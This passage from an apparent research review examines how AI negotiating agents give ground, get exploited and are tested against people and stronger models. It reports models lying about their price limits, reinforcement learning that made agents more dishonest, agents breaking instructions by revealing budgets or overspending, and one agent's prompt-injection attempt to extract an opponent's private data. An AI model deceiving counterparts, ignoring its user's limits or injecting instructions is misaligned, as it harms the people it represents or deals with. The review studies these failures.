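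The aligned agents also took advantage of partners that never retaliated. In Split No-Comm, they earned 134 points against a cooperative agent. Full cooperation would have earned them about 128, based on the researchers' statement that 109.8 is 86% of the maximum. In Trust-and-Split, the aligned agent finished ahead of its cooperative partner but below the 49.9 points that two cooperative agents earn, so both would have done better by cooperating fully.

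The averages also obscure failed training runs. In Trust-and-Split, two of the eight runs produced greedy agents. If those two averaged 27.5 points with copies of themselves, the other six averaged about 46, close to full cooperation. A developer could discard the failed runs, but only if testing revealed the failure.

In the more demanding test, the researchers froze an aligned agent and trained a new one against it with ordinary reinforcement learning, as they had done with GPT-OSS-120B. The new agent found no way to profit from exploiting the frozen agent and learned to cooperate, although the researchers tried only one kind of learner.

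The method may not transfer easily to other models. All the successful agents came from the Qwen 2.5 family. When Piche and colleagues applied the same settings to Olmo 3, another open model with seven billion parameters, all three runs broke down after about 400 steps and produced malformed text.

The experiments also involved only two players. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives a version of the formula for larger groups, which multiplies the agent's record by the sum of all the other agents' advantages. Because the record doesn't show who caused a loss, after a free rider hurts the agent, the formula gives extra credit for hurting any member of the group, including those who contributed. Agents might still learn to target free riders, but not from this term alone.

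Training also requires the other agent's rewards, which are used to calculate B(t). The researchers knew these rewards because they ran both sides of every game. The trained agent plays without them. But a company that wanted to keep training its agent this way on real negotiations would need to know how much each deal was worth to the other party, which the other party has good reason to hide.

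## How models give ground in bargaining

A price negotiation has no single move that counts as defection, but a buyer can exploit a cooperative seller by opening with an extreme offer, lying about what it can afford, or keeping its offer unchanged while the seller makes concessions. A seller can do the same to a buyer.

The table uses the house sale from *LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) to show how much each tactic can gain. The asking price is $240,000. The seller's reservation price is $225,000 and the buyer's is $235,000, so the surplus is $10,000. Each side knows only its own reservation price. In the first row, both sides open with moderate offers and meet halfway. In the other rows, the buyer uses one of the tactics and the seller keeps cooperating.

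| Buyer's behavior | Seller's behavior | Price | Buyer's share | Seller's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens at $226,000 | Opens at $234,000 and splits the difference | $230,000 | 50% | 50% |
| Opens at $218,000 | Opens at $234,000 and splits the difference | $226,000 | 90% | 10% |
| Falsely claims it can pay at most $227,000 | Believes this and splits the $2,000 that seems to be left | $226,000 | 90% | 10% |
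| Opens at $226,000 and never moves | Keeps lowering its price until they agree | $226,000 | 90% | 10% |

Splitting the difference is only as fair as the opening offers. Each dollar the buyer takes off its opening offer lowers the final price by 50 cents. Conceding only as much as the buyer does, much like tit-for-tat, would protect the seller from a buyer that makes no concessions, but not from an extreme opening offer. If the buyer opens at $218,000 and the seller at $234,000, equal concessions still lead to the midpoint, $226,000.

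An even split is the closest equivalent to mutual cooperation here, although no rule makes half the correct share. A seller that accepts $226,000 gets $4,000 less than an even split would give it. This would not count as a loss under the standard used earlier for the prisoner's dilemma, which compares the result with what the seller can guarantee itself. Here that is zero, which it gets by walking away.

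### Opening offers

Shah and colleagues had copies of four small OpenAI models negotiate over this house, 100 times per model, and compared them with people from an earlier experiment.

| Negotiators | Median price | Seller's share of surplus |
|---|---|---|
| People | $230,000 | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | $228,500 | 35% |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | 13% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | $225,000 | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | $225,000 | 0% |

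When playing the buyer, the models anchored their offers at $225,000, exactly the seller's limit, and several models revealed that limit early when playing the seller, despite instructions not to. Each model played both sides, so the buyers didn't win by being more capable.

A negotiator with good alternatives and plenty of time should be able to hold out for more. Shah and colleagues wrote such advantages and disadvantages into the prompts, but the models mostly ignored them. When the prompt also described the house and its neighborhood, three of the four models settled at the same median price whether the seller was strong or weak. The fourth, o4-mini, got $235,000 for the weak seller and $226,300 for the strong one. Leaving out the description mattered more. Without it, GPT-4.1 mini's price fell from between $230,000 and $233,800 to $225,000 in all six scenarios.

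In *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?* (2024), Bianchi, Chia and colleagues introduced the NegotiationArena platform and found a correlation of 0.716 between the first price and the final price in 100 sales between copies of GPT-4. Each counteroffer tended to fall near the average of the last two offers. However, the seller's cost varied between games, and a seller with higher costs would both open and settle higher, so part of the correlation would exist without anchoring.

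Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, found the same pattern in a setting where that explanation fits less well. They had copies of Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, negotiate a car sale and randomly varied how much each side cared about the price. The final price was strongly related to the first price anyone proposed and only weakly related to how much either side cared.

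### Concessions that earn nothing

The car sale had ten terms, including the price, the model of car, the interior and the warranty, so both sides could gain by trading concessions. A seller who cares mostly about price, for example, should give the buyer the interior it wants and charge more for it. To do this well, the seller needs to know the buyer's priorities. Cosentino and colleagues therefore gave neither side, one side or both a ranked list of the other's priorities, and ran 100 negotiations for each setup. Each side's score runs from 0, which is as bad as walking away, to 1, which is its best possible contract.

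| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Telling only the seller what the buyer wanted raised the buyer's average score and lowered the seller's, but these averages cover only completed deals, and more negotiations failed in this condition. If failures count as zero, the buyer's gain disappears (0.57 before and 0.56 after), and the seller's score falls by more, from 0.39 to 0.31. When Cosentino and colleagues repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1, failures did not rise, the buyer gained 0.07, and the informed seller gained nothing.

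The models' written reasoning usually identified the other side's priorities correctly and early. But in turns where they gave the other side something it wanted, they typically gained little or nothing on their own top priorities, and sometimes conceded on those too. When the two sides wanted different cars, interiors, warranties or service packages, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases, depending on the item. Sellers who gave way on the car or the interior got almost the same price as sellers who didn't, with an average difference of less than $1,000.

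Making the models plan their trades did not fix this. Before each offer, they had to write down what they would give up and what they would demand in return. Among informed agents, failed negotiations rose from 13% to 20%, and the deals were no more efficient. In one case, each side made a proposal that was sensible by itself, but the second undid the first. The buyer conceded on the down payment in return for a $7,000 trade-in allowance, and the seller then added accessories in return for putting the allowance back to $5,000.

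A model may raise its offer when nobody has asked for more. In one NegotiationArena game, GPT-4 had $100 to divide and offered GPT-3.5 half. GPT-3.5, which had no money, misunderstood the rules and suggested that both players put in $50. GPT-4 pointed out the mistake and raised its offer to $60. After another confused reply, it offered $70, which GPT-3.5 accepted.

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with people and with Bayesian agents, which are programs built to bargain well. Groups of three traded colored chips for nine turns. For most colors, each player had a private value of between 10 cents and $1 a chip. Some groups were made up of people (216 in all), some of copies of GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro, and some of Bayesian agents. A Bayesian agent estimates what chips are worth to the other players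 by ruling out values that conflict with the trades they accept or refuse, then proposes the trade with the highest expected gain.

The Bayesian agents asked for more chips than they gave and had many offers refused, but they created the most surplus. People tended to offer about one chip for each one they requested, while the models sometimes offered as many as five. Offering five for one can make sense if the five are nearly worthless to the proposer, but many of the models' proposals would have left the proposer worse off. GPT-4o groups still created about as much surplus as groups of people. The group total doesn't show who gave ground, because one member gains what another loses in a bad trade.

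### Knowing more and getting less

Bargaining theory generally predicts that a side that knows the other's reservation price, while keeping its own secret, will take most of the surplus. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) found the opposite. Its agents bargained over groceries, such as a kilogram of rice worth between $1.20 and $2.10 to the seller and between $2.10 and $3.00 to the buyer. In each of up to six rounds, both sides sent a message and a price at the same time. Once the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint. An agent that didn't know the other side's limit knew only the range it came from.

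The table compares games in which neither side knew the other's limit with games in which one side did. Each model played a copy of itself.

| Model | Buyer's share, neither informed | Buyer's share, buyer informed | Seller's share, neither informed | Seller's share, seller informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53% | 32% | 47% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 52% | 35% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-5.2 | 49% | 37% | 51% | 33% |
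| GPT-5.5 | 44% | 33% | 56% | 41% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 40% | 35% | 60% | 42% |

Every model did worse in both roles when it knew the other side's limit, largely because of its opening offers. An uninformed agent opened near the favorable end of the range, so the other side would have taken a loss by accepting about two thirds of its first offers. When both sides knew the limits, this was true of only 5% to 7% of first offers. The informed agent opened more modestly and then gave more ground. This matches the second row of the house-sale table, with the extreme opening here resulting from not knowing the other side's limit.

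The design made extreme openings safe because the two ranges never overlapped, so a profitable deal always existed. At least 97.5% of negotiations ended in one. A tough opening would be riskier in a market where the other side often walks away.

Models can also bargain worse when the other side's messages reveal more about it. In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models against a simulated counterpart whose prices followed fixed rules. In some versions, the tone of its messages reflected how accommodating or aggressive it was, which should have helped the models. In others, the tone revealed little. All 13 models took a smaller share of the surplus when the tone was informative, by 0.9 to 6.3 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues think that friendly messages led the models to concede too much and that pressure disrupted their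 bargaining.

### False claims, pleading and insults

Bianchi and colleagues tested the effect of tone by telling one GPT-4 agent to fake desperation or to insult its opponent. In a game where the first player had $100 to divide and the second could make counteroffers, an ordinary second player almost never got more than half. An insulting second player won 82% of the games that had a winner, but more of its negotiations failed and left both players with nothing, so its average payoff stayed at about $49. Faking desperation was safer, and across the experiments it raised payoffs by up to 20% against an ordinary GPT-4.

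More recent models still mislead each other about prices. In the grocery experiment, a Claude Opus 4.7 seller claimed a minimum price about $1 above its real one. GPT-5.2 rated the informed agents' honesty on a scale from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (helpful even against their own interest), and every model averaged between 1.0 and 1.3. Uninformed agents averaged 2.3 to 2.7 on a similar scale for credulity, slightly above the neutral point of 2. A second judging model, GLM 5.2, also gave low honesty scores but put some of the credulity scores below 2, so the evidence for excessive credulity is weaker than the evidence for dishonesty.

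The misled side still finished ahead despite its credulity. That changed when Miceli-Barone and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward Qwen3-8B, a small open model, for the share of the surplus it won. With either of two learning algorithms, a trained buyer lowered the price by about 45% of the surplus against an untrained seller, and its honesty score fell by about 0.35. Trained sellers raised the price by 35% or 47% of the surplus, depending on the algorithm, and their honesty scores fell by 0.44 or 0.72. With the first algorithm, the untrained buyer's credulity also rose by 0.46 points.

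With the second algorithm, the average price was slightly above what the goods were worth to the buyer. The buyer's average result fell from 63% of the surplus to a loss of 3%. This is exploitation even by the strict standard, since the buyer could have refused the deal and lost nothing.

Trained buyers and sellers gained their advantage in different ways. When the researchers removed the messages and left only the prices, one trained buyer's advantage shrank from 22% of the surplus to 1%, so its advantage had depended on what it wrote. The trained seller's advantage came from its aggressive prices, but the seller needed messages to close deals. Without them, its deal rate fell from 63% to 2.5% in one condition.

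Miceli-Barone and colleagues also trained one model to play both roles against itself. After training, outcomes favored sellers and fewer negotiations ended in a deal. In one condition, the two sides together captured 83% of the available surplus, down from 90% before training. Piche and colleagues also found that training for individual profit made their agents greedy, and in both studies the pair ended up with less in total.

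### Delay and bad contracts

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) compared bargaining by nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba with a calculated rational solution. A seller who can make an item for $30 negotiates a quantity and a total payment with a buyer who resells it for $60. Only the buyer knows whether demand will be high (80 items on average) or low (40). They take turns making offers for up to ten rounds, and the prompt gives each side a discount factor, the fraction of its value that money keeps after each round of delay.

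In the solution, a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, each side plays its best reply given its beliefs and updates those beliefs from the other side's moves. The table compares this equilibrium with how each model negotiates with a copy of itself.

| Negotiators | Deals reached | Rounds | Share of possible surplus | Share after the cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational solution | 100% | 1.25 | 100% | 96.4% |
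| Most capable models | 100% | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% |
| Middle tier | 99.9% | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% |
| Older models | 96.8% | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% |

The most capable models found better contracts but took longer, so they did only as well as the older ones once payoffs were discounted for delay. Some of the delay came from the seller's first offer. A rational seller would design that offer so that the buyer's response revealed its demand. Models playing the seller instead proposed about 60 items, halfway between high and low demand, which suited neither kind of buyer. The penalty for delay is partly artificial, because a round between two models takes seconds and the discount factors exist only in the prompt. A company would lose that much only if each round held up its business.

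Patience should also determine who gets the surplus. In the standard theory of alternating offers without private information, the side that proposes first gets a share of

(1 − b)/(1 − ab),

where a is its own discount factor and b is the other side's. A proposer at 0.9 facing an opponent at 0.4 gets 94%, because the opponent loses so much by waiting. In the supply-chain game, the rational solution gives a patient buyer about 91% of the surplus and an impatient one about 13%. The models' buyers got 71% and 40%. The side with the advantage thus gave up 20 to 27 percentage points that it could have held out for.

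Some of the older models also agreed to contracts that lost money, even though the prompt told them to reject such offers. This happened in 36% of negotiations for GPT-4o mini and 20% for Qwen2.5-14B, compared with none for the most capable models. In most of these cases, the buyer paid more than it could expect to earn from resale.

### Generosity or lack of skill

A model may give ground because its training has made it considerate of the other side, or because it is bad at pursuing its own side's interests. The difference matters to anyone deploying a model, because an instruction to bargain harder might make it less generous but can't give it a skill it lacks.

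An experiment could separate generosity from lack of skill by telling the model the other side's reservation price, so that ignorance can't explain its concessions, and then changing only its goal. If the model concedes less when told that only its own profit matters, it was being generous. If it concedes just as much, it either lacks the skill to do better or isn't following the goal. Researchers could also check whether the value the model loses goes to the other side, as it would with a gift, or to nobody, as it does with delays and failed deals.

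None of these studies ran the full experiment, and Qian and colleagues say that theirs can't separate the possible causes. Bianchi and colleagues came close to running the second half. They gave GPT-4 buyers a reservation price about ten times the seller's cost, and in 41% of games the buyer responded to the seller's first price with a higher offer. Telling the buyer to be self-interested made no significant difference, which suggests a lack of skill.

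Cosentino and colleagues told their informed agents never to concede anything without getting something in return, and the agents did so anyway. That also suggests a lack of skill, but the same prompts said that making a deal was important and that any deal above the agent's limit was better than none, so an agent that conceded to secure a deal was following part of its instructions. The loss-making contracts in Liang and Xu's study are clearer evidence of a lack of skill, because the prompt forbade them.

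Results from self-play are also evidence against a general tendency to be generous. When two copies of Alibaba's Qwen3-Max negotiated in the supply-chain game, the buyer took 91% of the surplus. A generally generous model would have held back as a buyer too. The model may still have learned to be generous only as a seller, on the view that sellers should accommodate their customers.

Zhang and colleagues did the first half of the experiment by giving each model their simulated counterpart's private information, namely its limit, urgency and attitude. They measured how far each model fell short of the best possible play, and how much of that gap closed once it had this information. For GPT-4o mini, 98% of the gap remained, and the test can't show whether it didn't know how to use the information or chose not to. Claude Opus 4.7 closed the whole gap, so it wasn't holding back out of generosity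 towards this counterpart.

The same model did worse in the grocery experiment when it knew the seller's limit: its share as a buyer fell from 52% to 35%. The seller was a copy of the model that opened with extreme offers, while Zhang and colleagues' counterpart followed fixed rules. Claude may know how to use a counterpart's limit but still be poor at resisting an extreme opening. Or it may have aimed for a fair price once it could see both limits, and then met the seller halfway. Changing its goal in the grocery experiment would help show which explanation is right.

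## What weaker negotiators lose to stronger agents and to people

When an agent bargains with its user's money, modest opening offers and quick concessions cost the user money. Experiments have estimated these losses by matching weaker models with stronger ones or by having people bargain with a model. The losses are real, but it is less clear how much of them comes from cooperating and how much from bargaining badly.

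### Weaker buyers and weaker sellers

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models haggle over 50 real products, including electronics, vehicles and houses. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost and only the buyer knew its budget. To estimate what a weak agent costs its user, they used DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and replaced it on one side with a weaker one. The table covers the 39 negotiations that ended in a deal for every pairing.

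| Buyer | Seller | Average discount from retail | Average price | Change in price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.11% | $1,423,090 | – |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 2.99% | $1,452,699 | +2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.14% | $1,454,633 | +2.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.08% | $1,438,834 | +1.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.35% | $1,221,980 | −14.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 13.09% | $1,314,796 | −7.6% |
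| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.27% | $1,325,570 | −6.9% |

The average prices are so high because of the houses, so the dollar figures reveal little about what someone would lose on a phone.

Two strong agents settled only about 6% below retail, so even a buyer that paid the full retail price would have paid only about 6.5% more than the strong buyer. An extra 2% is therefore a substantial part of what a buyer could lose, and GPT-3.5 gave up half the discount.

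The 14% that Zhu, Sun and colleagues describe as lost profit is the fall in the average sale price, so sellers lose a larger share of their profit. For example, if a seller paid $70 for an item that a strong agent would sell for $100, and a weak agent sells it for $86, the profit drops from $30 to $16, or by almost half.

The table also leaves out negotiations that failed. When selling, GPT-4.1 earned 13.3 times GPT-3.5's total profit over the whole experiment, and DeepSeek-R1 earned 12 times GPT-3.5's total. GPT-3.5 closed many deals but made little on each. GPT-4o mini made the highest profit per sale but closed too few sales.

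In this study, six versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters bargained with one another, and the larger ones got better prices in both roles. But Shah and colleagues found that better models were not better negotiators among the four they tested, so a user can't assume that a more capable model will get a better price.

### Purchases over budget

An agent can also lose money by breaking a limit its user set. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* gives an example from the same research. A buyer wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone that usually costs $1,000. The agent negotiated a discount and bought it for $900.

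Zhu, Sun and colleagues gave each buyer one of five budgets, from 80% of the wholesale cost to 120% of the retail price. With the lowest budget, no price could suit both sides. The agents were told to reject any deal outside their limits, but Qwen2.5-7B went over budget at a rate of 11.8% and GPT-3.5 at a rate of 6.3%. As sellers, the two models accepted prices below cost at rates of 7.9% and 5.8%, respectively.

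Agents that negotiated well did not always stay within budget. OpenAI's o3 was the best of the nine at moving prices in its favor, yet its over-budget rate was 2.7%, compared with 0.4% for GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o mini also closed fewer deals, which gave it fewer chances to exceed a budget. These violations are hard to explain as generosity, because an agent could have been generous with its user's money while staying within the budget.

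Overpayment is a better example of exploitation. When buyers had budgets of 120% of the retail price, several of the older models sometimes paid more than retail. This often happened after the seller asked for the buyer's budget early in the conversation. The buyer revealed it, despite instructions not to unless necessary, and the seller then based its price on it.

Even buyers that paid less than retail settled too easily when their budget was at or above the retail price, and tended to accept any offer within it. The average discount was almost 9 percentage points smaller at the highest budget than at the lowest. Part of that gap may arise because a buyer with a small budget can complete a purchase only at a large discount. Still, a user who tells an agent their bank balance, instead of what the item is worth to them, may lead it to spend more.

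### Opus against Haiku in an office market

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents traded real goods on behalf of real people. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how they wanted their agent to behave. Each agent then had $100 to spend and a week to trade with the others on Slack, without consulting the employee it represented. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods.

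Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market with the same people. In two of the four versions, Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model, represented everyone. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. The comparison is unusually well controlled because the models were assigned at random and different models tried to sell the same person's belongings.

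People with Opus completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. For the 161 items that sold at least twice across the four versions, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences were 13% and 12% of the average price, $20.05. Some gaps were much larger. Opus sold a lab-grown ruby for $65 and Haiku sold it for $35, partly because Opus opened at $60 and several buyers bid the price up, while Haiku opened at $40 and let the buyer bring it down. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

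Anthropic also reports an average price of $24.18 when Opus sold to Haiku, compared with $18.63 when Opus sold to Opus. That gap is probably a less reliable measure of Haiku's disadvantage, because the two averages may cover different goods.

The people who lost money mostly didn't notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means fair to both sides, they gave Opus's deals an average of 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Twenty-eight people were represented by Opus in one mixed market and by Haiku in the other. When they ranked the results without knowing which model had produced them, 17 preferred Opus's and 11 preferred Haiku's. Random choices would produce a split at least this uneven about a third of the time.

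This may be because the two sets of purchases contained different items, and a person who likes a secondhand book may not care whether it cost $8 or $10. Complaints are therefore a poor way to detect a weak agent.

### Five models and 15,000 negotiations

In December 2026, Yale drew attention to an analysis of 15,000 simulated negotiations among five leading models (Newsroom America, *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks*, 2026). The announcement didn't name the models, but its description matches *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026), which tested five models from 2025. Each model bought from and sold to every model, including itself, over the same 600 listings, 400 of which allowed a profitable deal. The seller posted a price first, and the two sides had up to ten rounds.

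The table shows each model's average share of the surplus across its opponents, for the listings where a profitable deal existed. The second and fourth columns of figures count failed negotiations as zero.

| Model | Share as buyer, deals only | Share as buyer, all talks | Share as seller, deals only | Share as seller, all talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47.2% | 46.3% | 77.0% | 73.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 43.4% | 72.6% | 66.6% |
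| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.1% | 33.1% | 49.6% | 45.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.1% | 32.1% | 57.7% | 54.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3% | 21.0% | 57.6% | 54.7% |

Sellers usually got more than half of the surplus, probably because they named the first price, so comparing two buyers who face the same seller better shows the effect of using a weaker model. Against an o3 seller, a buyer using o3 kept 32.3% of the surplus, while one using Gemini 2.5 Flash kept 11.6%. On a surplus of $100, the weaker model would cost the buyer about $21.

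Flash made the largest concessions of any buyer, giving up 67% of its remaining room in an average round, and it finished its negotiations quickly. Despite these concessions, it closed the fewest deals, 86.4% compared with 98.0% for o3. Bergemann and colleagues conclude that a model that is agreeable by default will do badly as a buyer.

The same data give reasons to doubt that agreeableness is the whole explanation. As a seller, Flash did about as well as GPT-4.1, so it does not generally give everything away. Among the sellers, o3 conceded fastest and still won the most. It had room to concede because it opened at about three times its cost, while the others opened at about twice theirs. If the item cost $100, o3 would open at $304 and still be asking $192 after giving up 55% of its margin. A seller that opened at $200 would be asking less, $157, even after giving up only 43% of its margin.

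For the other 200 listings, the seller's limit was above the buyer's, so both sides should have walked away. When o3 was the buyer, GPT-4.1 still sold below its own limit in 11.5% of these negotiations, and Flash did so in 9.5%. When copies of o3 played each other, the seller never did.

### Separating cooperativeness from skill

In a negotiation over price alone, the two agents' shares of the surplus add up to 100%, so the worse bargainer gets less than half even if neither agent is trying to cooperate. Replacing one model with another changes arithmetic, judgment and willingness to concede all at once, so a loss to a stronger model doesn't show which of these caused it.

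A competition run by MIT comes closer to measuring how much agents lose from cooperativeness alone. As in Axelrod's tournaments, people submitted strategies that played one another, but here the strategies were written instructions for a language model. MIT Sloan reports more than 180,000 negotiations and entrants from more than 40 countries. An earlier version of the study, *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson et al., 2025), covers about 120,000. Every agent in that version ran on GPT-4o mini, so no agent had a more capable model than its opponent.

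GPT-4.5 rated how strongly each set of instructions emphasized warmth, meaning friendliness and empathy. Warm agents reached more deals, and their counterparts rated the experience more highly. In the deals they reached, however, warm agents won less for themselves, while dominant agents won more. In negotiations over several issues, such as a lease or a job offer, warm agents still earned more overall because they reached more deals. Vaccaro and colleagues report this overall gain only for those negotiations, not for the sale of a chair, where price was the only issue.

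Warm agents' lower earnings per deal could come partly from which deals they complete, rather than from accepting worse terms in the same deals. Suppose a cold agent meets ten counterparts, makes deals with the six easiest and earns $20 from each. A warm agent earns the same $20 from each of those six and also makes deals with three tougher counterparts, for $8 each. The warm agent averages only $16 per deal but earns $24 more in total.

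The entrants also wrote their own instructions, so someone who asked for a warm agent may have given it better or worse advice on other matters, and the study can't fully separate the two effects. In one negotiation, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI帮你讨价还价？* (2026), an agent tried to get private information from its opponent through prompt injection, planting text that the other model might mistake for an instruction. A model that followed the planted text would lose because of a security flaw, even if it was a tough negotiator.

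Project Deal offers some evidence that bargaining style matters less than skill. Some employees had told their agents to bargain hard, and others had asked them to be nice to colleagues. Aggressive instructions did not significantly affect whether an item sold or how much a buyer paid. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but this advantage mostly disappeared once Anthropic accounted for their higher asking prices. That adjustment may hide a real effect, since asking for more is one of the main ways to bargain hard. With only 69 people, the experiment could also have missed a modest benefit.

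Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) was a more controlled sequel in which employees' agents traded books. Anthropic reran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the model again affected how well an agent negotiated more than the instructions did. Still, agents told to be tough and unsparing did slightly better, 凤凰网科技 reports, citing the *Financial Times*. Some of the more cooperative agents knowingly accepted books that their owners had ranked lower so that everyone would go home with one. Their cooperation benefited people who would otherwise have had no book, rather than opponents taking advantage of them.

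### Business students against GPT-5

People can also lose to stronger agents. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 against students at the end of a negotiation course at an American business school. In the first exercise, each student sold a property to GPT-5, negotiating only the price. Across 68 completed deals, the students got 39.7% of the surplus and GPT-5 got 60.3%. With a surplus of $10,000, as in the house sale described earlier, the average student would have received $1,030 less than an even split.

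The students were always the sellers, so the result may partly reflect an advantage for buyers in this particular case. A comparison with students selling to other students would have helped rule that out. GPT-5 got a significantly larger share than the students both with and without additional software that helped it track the other side's preferences and plan its next message.

In the second exercise, students and GPT-5 negotiated a job offer with seven issues, and students could play either side. The students had just received coaching on this kind of negotiation, while GPT-5 had the additional software. Across 40 completed deals, the students got 53.8% of the surplus, which was not significantly different from half. The two exercises differ in too many ways to show whether coaching changed the result.

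In thousands of other negotiations, 13 models played one another, and a language model rated each negotiator's reputation and counted its lies. Models with better reputations than their opponents tended to win less of the surplus. The estimated loss is 22.8 percentage points for each full point of reputation, but the models' scores ranged only from about 0.55 to 0.65, so the best-regarded model would lose a little over 2 percentage points to the worst-regarded one. A good reputation did not prevent a model from winning, since GPT-5 had one of the two best and was also the strongest negotiator in several of the rankings.

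Lying also had a small association with winning. Gemini 3 Pro lied in about 40% of cases and Grok 4 in about 11%. If the study's estimate treats lie rates as fractions, a difference that large is associated with gaining less than one additional percentage point of the surplus.

Some of the value that weaker models lost did not go to the other side. In another job negotiation, pairs of students created 87% of the available value, two copies of GPT-5 created 96%, and two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 created 80%. Exploitation does not explain the 20% that the Claude pair missed, because neither copy received it.

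### A shopkeeper and its customers

Anthropic's *Project Vend*, which began in 2025, is the clearest case of people profiting from a model's willingness to please. A Claude agent nicknamed Claudius ran a small store in Anthropic's San Francisco office with the help of Andon Labs, an AI safety company. It chose the stock and dealt with its customers, who were Anthropic employees, over Slack. Its instructions, which Willison quotes in part in *Project Vend*, included the words "Your task is to generate profits" and did not ask for generosity.

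The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money by selling below cost* reports that the first shopkeeper, Claude Sonnet 3.7, lost money over a month by selling below cost and handing out discounts. An employee who talks the shop into a discount exploits its readiness to agree, while a customer who buys something the shop priced below cost without being asked benefits from a pricing error. The shop's total loss includes both.

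A shopkeeper with repeat customers can refuse to bargain with anyone who has taken advantage of it, but only if it remembers them. The store's full history was too long for the model to read at once, so Claudius relied on its own notes. If it didn't write down who had talked it into a discount, the same person could try again.

For the second phase, Anthropic moved to newer models and added tools. One tool let Claudius create payment links and collect the money before ordering an item, which Anthropic says reduced the risk of customers cheating it. Another was software for keeping customer records. Anthropic also put a second agent, Seymour Cash, in charge as chief executive to set targets and approve decisions.

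The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that after Cash arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of items given away fell by half, but it calls the results mixed. Cash also turned down more than a hundred of Claudius's requests for lenient treatment of customers, according to a passage from Anthropic's report quoted on Hacker News. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared as the phase went on, according to a chart caption reproduced in MarketNews' *Project Vend*.

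It isn't clear which change caused the improvement. Anthropic kept adjusting the shop and says there was no clean break between the two phases. A count of discounts would also miss other ways of giving money away, such as refunds. And the customers may have become easier to deal with. *Project Vend*, an account of the second phase, lists attempts to buy gold bars below their market value and to win discounts through manipulation, but it also says that employees' efforts to trick the shop declined. A decline like that can make a shop look better defended than it is. Anthropic then took the experiment to the newsroom of the *Wall Street Journal*, a harder test than the office had become, where reporters tried both the old and the new set-up.

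## Instructions, internal steering and institutions that limit exploitation

Anthropic told a language model agent running a shop to make a profit, but customers still talked it into discounts. Instructions are easy to add, but a model may not follow them. Two other approaches also avoid retraining the model. A developer can change the model's internal activations while it runs, or a market operator can change the rules so that exploiting a cooperative agent is no longer profitable.

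### Telling a model how to play

The most obvious instruction is to play tit-for-tat. When Piche and colleagues gave an untrained model this instruction, it worked in the prisoner's dilemma but not in their two games about dividing items. One likely reason is that copying the other player's last move is a clear rule only when there are two possible moves. If a partner asks for seven of ten coins, the model has to decide whether the request was greedy before it can respond in kind.

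Even in the prisoner's dilemma, it is an open question whether an opponent could persuade the model to abandon the rule. Piche and colleagues trained opponents to exploit other models, but they don't report training any against the prompted model.

Vaguer instructions offer less protection. Phelps and Russell found that GPT-3.5 in a cooperative role kept forgiving constant defectors. Warning GPT-4 that the other player might make mistakes made it more forgiving, but an opponent who knew about the warning could pass off a deliberate defection as a mistake.

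Another approach is to have the model predict the other player's move before choosing its own. *Agentic Large Language Models* calls this social chain-of-thought prompting and describes it as a remedy for poor coordination in games where both players want to make the same choice. It is less clear that it would help against exploitation. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, even a perfect prediction gives the model no reason to cooperate. To have one, the model would need to predict how the other player will respond in later rounds. There seems to be no test of whether this makes a model harder to exploit.

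In bargaining, the natural instruction is to guard the reservation price. The sellers who revealed their limits in the house sale and the buyers who went over budget when haggling over real products all had such instructions. Models therefore sometimes break the instruction, but these failures don't show how much it helps when they follow it. Measuring that would require running the same negotiations without the instruction.

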